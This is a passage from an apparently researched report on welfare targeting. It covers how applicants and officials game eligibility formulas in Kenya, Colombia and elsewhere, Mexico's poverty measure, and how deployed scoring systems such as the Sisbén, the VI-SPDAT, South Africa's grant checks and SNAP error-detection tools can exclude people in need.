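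The false answers are still a problem, even though the survey in which people denied owning televisions wasn't used to choose recipients. The government uses that survey to calculate poverty rates, and officials had used an earlier round of it to help fit the formulas in the 640-village experiment. If better-off families deny owning televisions, a formula fitted to their answers will underestimate how strongly a television indicates wealth, so it will make mistakes even about applicants who tell the truth.

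The experiment can't show how many people lied in the census itself, because provinces without the television question have no answers to compare. It also had independent records only for televisions and SIM cards, so the researchers had to rely on what people reported about toilets, even though going without a toilet would be much worse for a family than going without a flat screen. We can also learn little from a new question with an unknown weight about how people would respond to a published rule with a large reward, such as one that takes away a family's payment when a child returns to school.

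### Paying people to fool an app

Secrecy reduces gaming, but it also prevents rejected applicants from checking the decision. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* describes a rule designed to work even when people know it. The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones, and paid them based on that use. The app imitated those that lenders use to judge borrowers.

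The researchers first collected data on participants' ordinary phone use and trained models to predict characteristics such as income and performance on an intelligence test. They then measured how hard each habit was to change by paying randomly chosen participants to change it, for example by making more calls or receiving fewer texts. Finally, they offered up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, to participants whom the app classified as a particular type of person, such as a high earner. Only some participants learned how the classification rule worked.

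The second stage gave sensible results. People could change the texts they sent more easily than the calls they made, and what they sent more easily than what they received. Complicated patterns, such as how much someone's call lengths varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

An ordinary regression chooses weights that fit people's behaviour before they know the rule. The new method chooses weights that will fit their behaviour afterwards. If *x* is a person's normal behaviour, *β* is the set of weights and *C* describes the cost of changing each habit, the model predicts that the person will shift to *x* + *C*⁻¹*β*. The method therefore picks the *β* that minimises

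Σ [*y* − *β* · (*x* + *C*⁻¹*β*)]²

where *y* is the true value, such as income, and the sum covers everyone in the training data. A habit with a large weight and a low cost will change a lot, so the method usually gives it a smaller weight.

Suppose texts sent and calls received predict income equally well, but calls are four times as hard to change. Two people have the same income, and only one of them games the rule. In the model, a habit adds *w*²/*h* to the gamer's score, where *w* is the habit's weight in the rule and *h* is how hard the habit is to change.

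| Weight on texts (cost 1) | Weight on calls (cost 4) | Unearned advantage for the one who games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |

Giving texts a small weight is better than ignoring them, and ignoring them is better than giving both habits equal weight. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' finding that an agency shouldn't drop an indicator merely because people can manipulate it.

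Companies more often keep the rule secret and refit it when people learn to game it. In the researchers' simulations, this could work badly or never settle on a stable rule, because each new rule gave people something new to game. This approach would be even harder for an aid agency, which may need years to collect the consumption data for refitting.

### What publishing the rule costs

When participants learned how the rule worked, the predictive performance of standard methods fell by 23% on average. With the new method, disclosure reduced performance by only about 8%. The researchers conclude that, in their setting, making a secret rule public would reduce performance by less than 8% if the designer prepares for it.

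These percentages describe how well the app predicted people's characteristics, so they don't mean that publishing a welfare formula would leave out 8% more poor families. But they weaken the usual excuse for secrecy. Jordan's National Aid Fund, for example, could estimate how much accuracy it would lose by publishing its 57 indicators, then decide whether the gain in accountability justifies that loss. It might find that only some weights are safe to publish.

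The stakes in the Kenyan experiment were far lower than in a programme that pays a family every month. Participants also had little time to learn from one another, and nobody sold them software to fake their calls. Everyone in the study had a smartphone, and the sample prize was for looking rich, while applicants for aid want to look poor. One can be much harder than the other, since making extra calls takes money and making fewer takes only restraint. An agency would need to measure the difficulty again among its own applicants, and might have to repeat the measurement as they learned how to game the test.

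People may also be unable to understand a published rule. The habits that were hardest to fake included how much the length of someone's calls varied, and few rejected applicants could check that figure or explain why it should affect their rent. A rule that used it would fail Lundgard's publicity criterion even if the agency published every weight. A rule based on the distance to the nearest clinic would be much easier to explain, and people would have to move house to game it, which is expensive.

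None of the four experiments selected people by a capability metric, so they don't show how well one would perform. The app experiment suggests a way to find out. An agency could ask volunteers whether they can reach a clinic, wash without help or leave the house alone, and then pay some to appear less able. If people could easily change their answers but not the results of a home visit, the agency would know which questions to check in person. It would also have to consider whether applicants could accept such a visit without humiliation.

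## National experience: poverty measures in Colombia and Mexico

The experiments in Indonesia and Kenya tested particular methods for a few years at most. Colombia has ranked households by a score called the Sisbén since 1995 and has redesigned it three times. Each redesign changed what the score measured, so researchers can compare metrics within one country where families and politicians had years to learn the rules.

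*Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (document 3877, 2016) sets out the history of Colombia's register of potential beneficiaries. It was issued by CONPES, the council that approves the country's economic and social policy. The register uses a score from 0 to 100, where a lower score means greater need. By 2016 it covered 35.8 million people, and twenty national programmes used the score to decide who was eligible.

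| Version | In use from | What the score approximated | Separate formulas for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisbén I | 1995 | Income | None (one national formula) |
| Sisbén II | 2005 | Living conditions, mainly education and health | Urban and rural areas |
| Sisbén III | 2011 | Living conditions: housing and services, health, education, vulnerability | 14 cities, other urban areas, rural areas |
| Sisbén IV | 2019 | Income, predicted from living conditions, work and belongings | Urban and rural parts of each department, and Bogotá |

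### The break at 47

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined interviews for the first Sisbén from 1994 to 2003. The main sample held about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of Colombia's population. Municipal staff interviewed families and entered the answers into software supplied by the central government. The software added up points for utilities, housing, education and demographics, which included income per person. Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance, the main benefit that depended on the score.

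At first many people thought that having an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most visibly before the 1997 election. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 a break appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47, the eligibility cutoff, with many families just below it and far fewer just above. The break grew until 2003.

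Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. The questionnaire allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, which don't bunch below 47. The researchers also applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, and got smooth distributions. They found that municipalities hadn't just moved on to poorer neighbourhoods either.

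They then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the original scores, so in general nobody had overwritten the final scores, and any cheating must have changed the answers. The researchers looked for families in the same municipality and month whose points were identical on all four components, and flagged the places where this was most common. They found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of respondents in a national survey from 1993, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk.

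Elections seem to have been part of the motive. The break at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger when the previous mayoral race had been closer by one standard deviation, or about 18 percentage points. This modest effect appeared only in the six months before an election, not in the preceding six months or the same months a year earlier. Colombian mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later. The break was also somewhat smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, though Camacho and Conover call this evidence only suggestive.

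In a rough calculation, Camacho and Conover estimated that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of that money probably still reached people in need. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 lived on about $49 a month each, compared with $36 for people scoring 25 or less and $682 for those scoring 75 or more. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that the cheating could have improved welfare if the people it helped were truly poor. But families without the right connections could not get insurance this way.

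The timing strongly suggests that releasing the formula mattered, although the public was also learning in those years that a low score was necessary. The government gave the second Sisbén a new questionnaire and kept its formula secret, but people could still guess that a poor address would help. The new score used the official class of a household's neighbourhood, and CONPES reports that residents asked to have theirs recorded as one of the lowest.

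### A capability index and its problems

The third Sisbén dropped the neighbourhood class. CONPES describes this version as based on the capability approach, but it mostly recorded functionings and living conditions, such as schooling and the state of the house. It also used facts about a family's surroundings, including the municipality's infant mortality rate.

The weights came from a statistical method called fuzzy sets, which based them on how common each answer was in the 2005 census. As a result, some rare conditions counted heavily, and eight of the 27 variables made up half the score. Neither Sen nor Nussbaum offers a reason to weight a deprivation by its rarity.

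By 2016 the planners wanted to bring income back, mainly because most programmes using the score gave people money or covered an expense, and so were aimed at families short of money. CONPES illustrates the problem with two families who had the same score. Family A had four members in an overcrowded house, three years of schooling on average and 260,000 pesos per person. Family B had two members, no overcrowding, five years of schooling on average and 570,000 pesos per person. But Family A was also worse off in housing and education, which the score already measured, so the example supports better weights at least as much as it supports adding income.

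The planners also simulated the score for households in a national survey, counted anyone scoring below 50 as eligible, and compared the result with two definitions of poverty. The earlier figures are for 2011 according to the document's chart, but for 2010 according to its text.

| Definition of poverty | Exclusion error, earlier | Exclusion error, 2015 | Inclusion error, earlier | Inclusion error, 2015 |
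|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 19.8% | 28.5% | 46.7% | 49.9% |
| Colombia's MPI | 16.5% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 64.8% |

Because these scores came from survey answers, false entries in the register can't explain the errors. CONPES attributes the inclusion errors partly to the old census weights. Some increase in inclusion errors was likely anyway, since poverty was falling while the cutoff stayed at 50. Exclusion errors rose when poverty was measured by income but hardly rose when it was measured by the MPI, which fits the planners' complaint better. The index of living conditions had become worse at finding people with little money, though not at finding people with several deprivations.

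### Old answers and false ones

The register was also out of date. About 74% of the people in it had information from 2009 to 2011. Families told researchers that they feared losing benefits if they reported a job or a new appliance. Those who wanted to correct their details waited three months on average for a new score, and up to nine months in some municipalities.

Other entries looked false. In national surveys, at most 7% of households gave a certain answer about their type of dwelling, but in the register the share was 24% in the large cities and 43% in rural areas. One family that had lived in a house reported in January that it now lived in a single room, and its score fell from 12 to 5.1 though nothing else had changed. Another family's score fell from 13.7 to 1.9 after the household grew and a member who had finished secondary school was recorded as having only primary education.

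Between 2011 and 2015, the share of registered people scoring below 50 rose from 70% to 78%. Over the same period, poverty fell by both the statistics office's income measure and its MPI. The MPI uses indicators similar to those of the third Sisbén, but it comes from a survey in which answers can't qualify anyone for benefits. The comparison is imperfect because people joined the register by request and its information was old. Still, a country is unlikely to get much closer to measuring the same conditions with and without benefits at stake.

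Municipal offices could calculate a provisional score before sending their data to the capital, so staff and residents could learn which answers lowered it, even without written guidance. CONPES proposed a single national database that municipalities could consult but not alter, with checks against other public records and clearer penalties for fraud. These changes kept the same questions but stopped municipal offices from calculating scores themselves.

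People living on the street could not get a score because the questionnaire was about a dwelling. Sixty-seven municipalities had listed 23,614 of them in their own records, but there was no national register.

### Selecting by income, setting goals by the MPI

The fourth Sisbén is a proxy means test that predicts income per person from a household's members, work, housing, belongings and health. Its weights come from a quantile regression, which predicts a chosen point in the range of incomes among households with the same traits, such as the median, instead of the average that an ordinary regression predicts. The planners chose this method because its results came closest to official poverty figures. They fitted it to 2015 data from a labour survey that the statistics office runs continuously, so they can update the weights without waiting for a census. Families A and B now score 36.7 and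 66.1.

CONPES says this version combines living conditions with income, but the formula uses living conditions only to predict income. A deprivation that is common among families with average incomes therefore hardly counts, however serious it is. CONPES partly recognised this and told programmes to also consult other indicators when choosing recipients.

Colombian ministries use a national Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) to track which deprivations are most common and whether they are falling. Families can't use their MPI scores to apply for benefits. The index has fifteen indicators in five equally weighted dimensions, and a household counts as poor if it is deprived in at least a third of the weighted indicators, the same cutoff as in the global MPI. The national development plan for 2010 to 2014 set a target of reducing multidimensional poverty to 22%, and the rate in 2014 was 21.9%.

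*Identificación de la pobreza en Colombia* (Muñetón-Santa, Pérez Aguirre and Orozco-Arroyave, 2024) compared the two measures using two sets of Sisbén records, one from a national sample of 3.7 million people and one covering 1.3 million people in Medellín. It counted people as poor by the Sisbén if they were in groups A or B, the two neediest.

| Group | National sample | Medellín |
|---|---|---|
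| Poor by both measures | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Poor by the Sisbén only | 37.7% | 14.7% |
| Poor by the MPI only | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Poor by neither | 26.6% | 75.7% |

The measures classify about 82% of people in Medellín the same way, but two unrelated lists of the same sizes would match on about 74% by chance. The researchers therefore used kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was about 0.3 in Medellín and lower in the national sample. Giving all fifteen indicators equal weight and trying other cutoffs never raised kappa above 0.36.

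In the national dataset, the Sisbén missed only about 14% of the people who were poor by the MPI, because it counted more than two-thirds of the sample as poor. In Medellín it missed 39% of them, or about 50,000 people. (The Medellín figures are approximate, since the table implies that 21% of the city's registered population is in groups A and B, but the article elsewhere says 27%.) Both measures used answers to the same questionnaire, so they disagree because of their formulas and cutoffs, not because one had better data. The disagreement doesn't show which measure is right. The article also describes four Medellín families whom the Sisbén classed as not poor although social workers thought they needed help. Such cases can show that the score misses people, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

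Muñetón-Santa and colleagues asked the planning department for the variables in the formula, but it refused, citing confidentiality and the country's macroeconomic stability. They trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to imitate the classification from the questionnaire answers. It classified people as poor or non-poor with 78% accuracy, averaged equally across the two groups. Outsiders with enough records can therefore reconstruct part of the rule, but a rejected family doesn't have a million records, so the secrecy harms rejected families most.

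### The move to a register of incomes

The planning department (DNP) now wants to replace the Sisbén with the Registro Universal de Ingresos (RUI), a register of incomes. DNP's presentation *Registro Universal de Ingresos* (2024) describes a hybrid approach that combines income from official records with a proxy means test. Decree 875 of 2024 (Función Pública) planned a three-phase transition. The transition began in Bogotá on 1 July 2026 with data from 47 public bodies, according to *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal* (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026).

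Under the new scores, about half of the families in two programmes, a cash transfer and a value-added tax refund, risked losing their payments. *Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén* (Erazo Velasquez, 2026) reported that the department received more than 112,000 complaints and requests in August alone. In September it was preparing a decree to keep the Sisbén until 31 July 2027. In October, Noticias RCN's *Gobierno de De la Espriella fija nueva fecha para la entrada* (2026) reported a new transition period while the department corrected faults in its models.

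Official records should be harder to falsify than a questionnaire, but a street vendor's earnings may not appear in any of the 47 databases. The complaints can't show how many of the threatened families were wrongly losing money and how many should never have received it. To find out, the department would need an independent survey of their circumstances and would have to decide whether to measure low income or deprivations.

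### Mexico's measure of social rights

Mexico's official poverty measure assesses income and deprivations separately instead of merging them into one score. A 2004 law on social development required the government to consider more than income, and created CONEVAL, a public council with academic members, to measure poverty. The method CONEVAL published in 2009 compares a person's income with the cost of a basic basket of goods. It also checks for six deprivations, each linked to a social right, in education, health services, social security, housing, basic household services and food.

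People are poor if their income is below the poverty line and they have at least one of the deprivations. They are extremely poor if they have at least three and couldn't buy enough food even by spending all their income on it. Someone with a low income and no deprivations counts as vulnerable, not poor.

Mexico's measure gives each deprivation the same weight, on the reasoning that no right matters more than another. Because a single unmet right is enough to count someone as deprived, the measure is closer than the global MPI to Nussbaum's view that capabilities can't replace one another. Ravallion's objection to weights still partly applies, because counting six rights equally treats an unfinished education as equivalent to a lack of food when deciding who has three deprivations.

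### Enrolled or treated

For health, the survey behind the measure records whether people belong to an insurance scheme or have a right to care from some provider, but not whether a clinic would treat them. Mexico changed its schemes several times, and the figures changed with them.

| Year | People without access to health services | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 38.4% | Seguro Popular, a public insurance scheme for people without social security, was still expanding |
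| 2018 | 16.2% | Seguro Popular had enrolled tens of millions |
| 2020 | 28.2% | INSABI, a new institute, had replaced it in January |
| 2022 | 39.1% | INSABI was still in place |
| 2024 | 34.2% | IMSS-Bienestar, another public provider, had taken over from INSABI |

INSABI promised free care to anyone without social security and did not require them to enrol. A woman whose Seguro Popular card had expired might go to the same clinic as before and still tell the interviewer that she belonged to no scheme. Part of the increase after 2018 may therefore reflect people not knowing what they were entitled to, but part was probably real, because the change of scheme disrupted services. INEGI, the national statistics office, found that households' health spending rose by about 40% between 2018 and 2020. This fits a loss of free care, but the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation.

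The health indicator also affected the poverty figures. About half of Mexicans lacked social security in 2022, so an income-poor person who lost health coverage was often already poor by the official measure. But losing coverage could give them a third deprivation and make them extremely poor. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of people with incomes below the extreme poverty line fell from 14.0% to 12.1%, and overall poverty fell from 41.9% to 36.3%. Official extreme poverty stayed at about 7%. An enrolment drive could have lowered the official extreme poverty rate without adding any doctors.

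People enrolled in health insurance may still be unable to get care, just as people may be unable to exercise a legal right. Counting visits to the doctor would be a poor substitute for counting enrolment, since healthy people make few. Colombia's MPI has one indicator for lacking health insurance and another for needing care and not getting it. A household counts as deprived by the second if, in the past month, a member had a health problem that didn't require a hospital stay and didn't see a health professional about it. Some people stay at home with a cold by choice, but this indicator is still a much better measure of whether care is available than enrolment is. It is especially useful in Colombia because the enrolment indicator can detect little deprivation there, as CONPES put insurance coverage at 97% in 2015.

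### From CONEVAL to INEGI

In July 2025 Mexico abolished CONEVAL and gave the job of measuring poverty to INEGI, which already ran the household survey. INEGI kept the method and published its first results that August, estimating that 29.6% of the population was poor in 2024. INEGI is constitutionally autonomous and doesn't run social programmes, so it has less reason than a ministry to want a low poverty figure.

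INEGI now both collects the survey answers and applies the poverty formula. In 2016 it reported that average household income had risen by about 12% in a year after inflation, but it had changed its fieldwork to reduce underreporting. CONEVAL, which then calculated the poverty figures, objected publicly that the new results could not be compared with earlier ones, and INEGI later produced a statistical model to restore the series. Today no separate public body would be responsible for detecting a similar problem.

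Outside researchers can do some of that checking as long as INEGI publishes the survey data and the calculation code. Publishing both carries little of the risk that worries Colombia's planners, because Mexican families gain nothing by tailoring their survey answers to the formula. But outside researchers could not correct the data if interviewers had asked a question differently from one year to the next.

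## Deployed systems: what happens when the target stands in badly for need

Mexico's health indicator recorded whether people belonged to an insurance scheme, when what mattered was whether a clinic would treat them. A poor stand-in like this distorts a percentage in a national statistic, but when an allocation system uses one, particular people can lose their care, housing or food. The table lists six systems by their target, the quantity that the system predicts, scores or tries to reduce.

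| System | Target | What the target stood for |
|---|---|---|
| US algorithm for extra medical care | Next year's health spending | Illness |
| VI-SPDAT, a US questionnaire for homeless people | Risks and crises that people report | Need for housing |
| Oregon's first ranking of treatments | Cost per year of healthy life | Value of treating a condition |
| South Africa's vetting for a cash grant | Bank deposits and entries in government databases | Being unable to support oneself |
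| Family Score in Andhra Pradesh, India | Predicted living conditions | Need for welfare support |
| US tools for checking food assistance | Payment errors | A well-run programme |

These cases help explain how a target can fail, but they don't show how often this happens. Journalists, courts and researchers mostly investigate systems that people have complained about, so there may be little public record of systems that work well.

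### Health spending and illness

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one that predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. The hospital whose records it analysed automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme.

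Sick people tend to cost more to treat, but someone who can't get to a doctor costs little, however ill they are. Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so at any score they were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

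According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The researchers also trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up about 14% of the top 3% when the model predicted costs, and about 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second comparison is probably a better guide to what a hospital could achieve, because a real model has to predict illness rather than observe it.

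The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined costs with health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. The new target is also imperfect, because its count of chronic conditions misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed and gives providers a reason to record more diagnoses, as insurers do in Medicare Advantage.

### Asking homeless people about their worst experiences

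Use of emergency rooms and ambulances also counts towards the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). Many American communities adopted this questionnaire after 2013 to decide which homeless people to house first. Its designers, OrgCode and Community Solutions, kept it short enough for a shelter worker or volunteer to complete in one conversation. Scores on the second version for single adults ran from 0 to 17. The guidance recommended considering people scoring 8 or more for permanent housing with support services, and people scoring 4 to 7 for shorter-term help with rent. It recommended no housing help for lower scores.

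Most of the points came from yes-or-no questions about harm and risk. Interviewers asked whether people had been attacked since becoming homeless, whether they had threatened to hurt themselves, and whether they did things like exchange sex for money or share needles. People earned points for what Wolff called shameful revelation. A woman who didn't want to tell a stranger about sex work could miss out on a flat, while someone who had worked out the scoring could get one by answering yes. Interviewers usually couldn't check the answers.

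In a 2019 analysis for the consultancy C4 Innovations, Wilkey and colleagues compared scores in communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. White people scored higher on average than people of colour, so they qualified for supportive housing more often. The gap alone doesn't prove that the questions were biased. If discrimination by landlords leaves Black people homeless when they would otherwise be coping, Black people in a shelter could be healthier on average than white people there. But the gap could also arise because people who distrust officials disclose less, or because some questions depend on having seen a doctor.

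To separate these explanations, researchers would need a measure of vulnerability that didn't come from the same interview. The evidence that the score measured vulnerability well was weak. In 2018, Brown and colleagues found that people's scores were often inconsistent between interviews and did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

OrgCode announced in late 2020 that it would phase out the tool, and no single successor has replaced it. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had already switched that year to a model that uses the county's own records. It predicts the chance that someone who stays homeless will have a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking or frequent emergency-room visits within a year. People no longer have to describe their worst experiences to get a score. But these targets still partly measure contact with services, so the model may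 underestimate the needs of someone who avoids hospitals. It also has little data on someone who has just moved to the county.

### Oregon's price for a healthy year

Around 1990, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line. To pay for this, it would cover only the treatments that came high enough on a ranked list. The first draft ranked treatments by a welfarist measure:

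cost per healthy year = cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years it lasts)

The quality-of-life scale ran from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and the ratings came partly from a telephone survey of about 1,000 residents. In 1991, the physician David Hadorn published the figures behind some of the strangest results.

| Treatment | Cost | Improvement | Years | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
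| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

The tooth cap therefore ranked slightly above a life-saving operation. Some of the draft's data were poor, but better data would not have fixed the problem, because a cheap treatment with a small benefit can always rank as high as an expensive one with a large benefit. Hadorn argued that the list conflicted with people's sense that they must rescue anyone whose life is in danger. The state commission responded by sorting treatments into broad categories, with many life-saving ones near the top, and then moving individual treatments by hand.

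The revised list still used the survey ratings, and in 1992 the federal government refused to approve it. Officials concluded that the list would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the ratings gave life with a disability a lower value than life without one. Suppose two treatments each cost $50,000 and extend a patient's life by 20 years. One restores full health, so a healthy year costs $2,500. The other leaves the patient using a wheelchair, which survey respondents rate at 0.6 of full health, so a healthy year costs about $4,170. The second treatment ranks lower, although its patient may want to live just as much as the other.

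The list ranked treatments rather than people, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis would have had the same claim to an operation as anyone else. The objection applies to treatments that save a life without removing a disability. Changing the ratings doesn't easily resolve it. If life in a wheelchair is rated 1, saving a patient who will use a wheelchair is worth as much as saving one who won't, but an operation that would let someone walk again is worth nothing. Asking disabled people for the ratings has a similar effect, since they often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. A planner could avoid the conflict by using separate numbers for saving a life and for improving one, but would then have to give up a single measure of welfare.

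Oregon removed the survey ratings, and the federal government approved the plan in 1993. The plan began in 1994 and insured more than 100,000 additional people. The commission had replaced the first list by then, so that list's formula was never used to deny anyone treatment.

### Every deposit counted as income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves. The grant is now R370 a month, about $23. Applicants apply online, and software looks for them in government databases on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks how much money reached their bank accounts that month. Under the rules challenged in court, anyone who received more than R624 in a month was ineligible, and the bank check took precedence if it disagreed with the databases.

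Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judge Twala (2025) ruled mostly in their favour. He found that the government did not keep its databases up to date, so people could lose the grant over a job or course that had already ended. The bank check was more current, but it treated every deposit as income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf. A man whose sister sends him R700 to buy their mother's medicine would fail the test. He couldn't correct the mistake on appeal, because the rules barred new evidence.

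The government estimated that 18.3 million people met the conditions, but only about 8 million receive the grant. The campaigners cited 2021 research suggesting that outdated employment data alone could cause 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants (35%) to be wrongly rejected. That estimate predates the stricter rules of April 2022, which required people to apply online and temporarily lowered the income limit to R350.

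Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April of that year, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The share approved was about 69% in both months, so the immediate fall in approvals came from fewer people applying. An audit of the software's decisions would have missed everyone who never applied.

The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for such a large programme. Twala accepted that abuse was a real risk, but noted that the agency running the grant had called the check a blunt instrument. He concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money. His order struck down both automated checks, the income limit, and the online-only rule. It also required appeals to accept new evidence, but allowed the form to keep asking about gifts and help from relatives.

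He also redefined the target, so that income meant regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support meant regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. This does more than correct errors about loans. A woman whose brother chooses to send her R2,000 every month could qualify, while one who earns R700 could not. On a resource-based account, that ranks them the wrong way round. But Twala reasoned that the constitution protects people who can't support themselves, and that a relative's generosity doesn't release the state from its duty. His definition is closer to a measure of capability than of money, because the first woman's R2,000 depends on her brother staying willing to help.

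It is uncertain whether any of this will last. The government appealed, estimating that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, about four times the R33.6 billion budgeted for 2024/25 (allAfrica, *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled three months later. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, but the policy meant to replace it is delayed until the court rules.

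### The Family Score

The Family Score, which the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur announced in September 2026, could also depend on how well a government keeps its records. The institute developed the system with the state government of Andhra Pradesh (Rediff, *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery*, 2026). A group of AI models estimates each household's social and economic conditions from data the government already holds, so no new survey is needed. Like phone-based targeting in Togo, this could be quick and cheap.

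The institute found that the models can determine households' conditions better than conventional surveys. The strength of this evidence depends on what the researchers compared both methods with. If they used detailed visits to the same homes, the models may be more accurate than a short questionnaire. But if they used another set of official records, the models could be reproducing the mistakes in those records. An average result could also hide large errors for migrants or for families who have little contact with the state.

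The first phase tested whether the models could replace surveys, so it can't show which families would lose support under the score. Before using the score to select recipients, Andhra Pradesh could visit a random sample of homes, including some missing from its databases, and publish the exclusion error for each group. It would also have to decide whether good living conditions should disqualify a household such as D, which has a solid house but lost income when the father was injured.

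### Fewer errors, fewer recipients

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. The federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of benefits, but under a 2025 law most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost, in most cases from October 2027. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%.

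FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, explains the calculation using the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits in a month. The state pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, because underpayments are added to overpayments, not subtracted from them. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that officials measure mistakes in denying or ending benefits separately, so wrongly refusing a family doesn't raise this rate, and that those mistakes don't affect how much of the cost a state has to pay.

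A state can therefore lower its error rate by losing recipients. Suppose that $2 million of the $10 million goes to households with irregular earnings, and that 10% of it is overpaid. The state starts asking these households for more documents, and half drop out, whether or not they were entitled to help. Payments fall to $9 million and errors to $500,000, so the rate falls to 5.6% and the state no longer has to share the cost. But $900,000 of the $1 million it stopped paying each month was correct, and the families need food as much as before. The rate also falls whenever people leave any other group with an error rate above the state's average, even if most of the money in that group was paid correctly.

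Several states are now buying AI to find errors in SNAP cases. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) describes Michigan's tool, which looks for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. In three months, it carried out 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives cases a risk score, and the supplier reported that it helped caseworkers find $130,000 in overpayments a month. Nevada says the system has not caused wrongful denials or delays. Officials in both states stress that people make the final decisions.

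Leaving decisions to humans doesn't remove the risk, because a flag can lead to another interview or a request for a payslip, which eligible people sometimes miss. Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied SNAP recipients who had to prove again that they qualified. Recipients with interviews later in the month had less time to reschedule a missed one. They were over 20% less likely to keep their benefits than people with earlier interviews, although the date had nothing to do with their eligibility. Those who lost benefits because of a later date missed out on an average of $600 over the following year.

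The poorest households may face the most checks. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) found that households at or near the maximum benefit tend to have more errors that count towards the official rate, and that models predict errors much more accurately when they include this information. The maximum goes to households with almost no income left after deductions. Even a model that predicts errors accurately can therefore send most of the extra paperwork to the people who would be hurt most by losing a month's food. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a correct case, which matters because an earlier Michigan system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years.

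SNAP enrolment fell by more than 13% in twelve months, according to PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026). Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) attributes the fall to new work requirements, stricter eligibility checks and backlogs. Nobody has shown how much AI contributed. The steepest drop is in Arizona, where ProPublica found that more than 400,000 people, nearly 47% of recipients, had lost benefits since July 2025. Arizona officials were trying to lower an error rate of 8.8% after the agency had lost many of its eligibility staff, and ProPublica's interviews suggest that some eligible people were turned away. Arizona is better evidence about the incentive to lower the error rate than about AI, since its problems included unanswered phones and closed interview desks.

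States can also reduce errors without buying AI. Iowa's health and human services department (Iowa HHS, 2026) reported a payment error rate below 6% and credited clearer policies, staff training and better case reviews. That rate can't show whether Iowa turned away anyone who qualified. A state could check by investigating a random sample of denied and abandoned applications, and judge its AI tool by those results as well as by the overpayments the tool finds. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria of the non-profit Code for America recommends trying new tools in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility.

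## Studies with people in poverty: what counts, and how they want to be assessed

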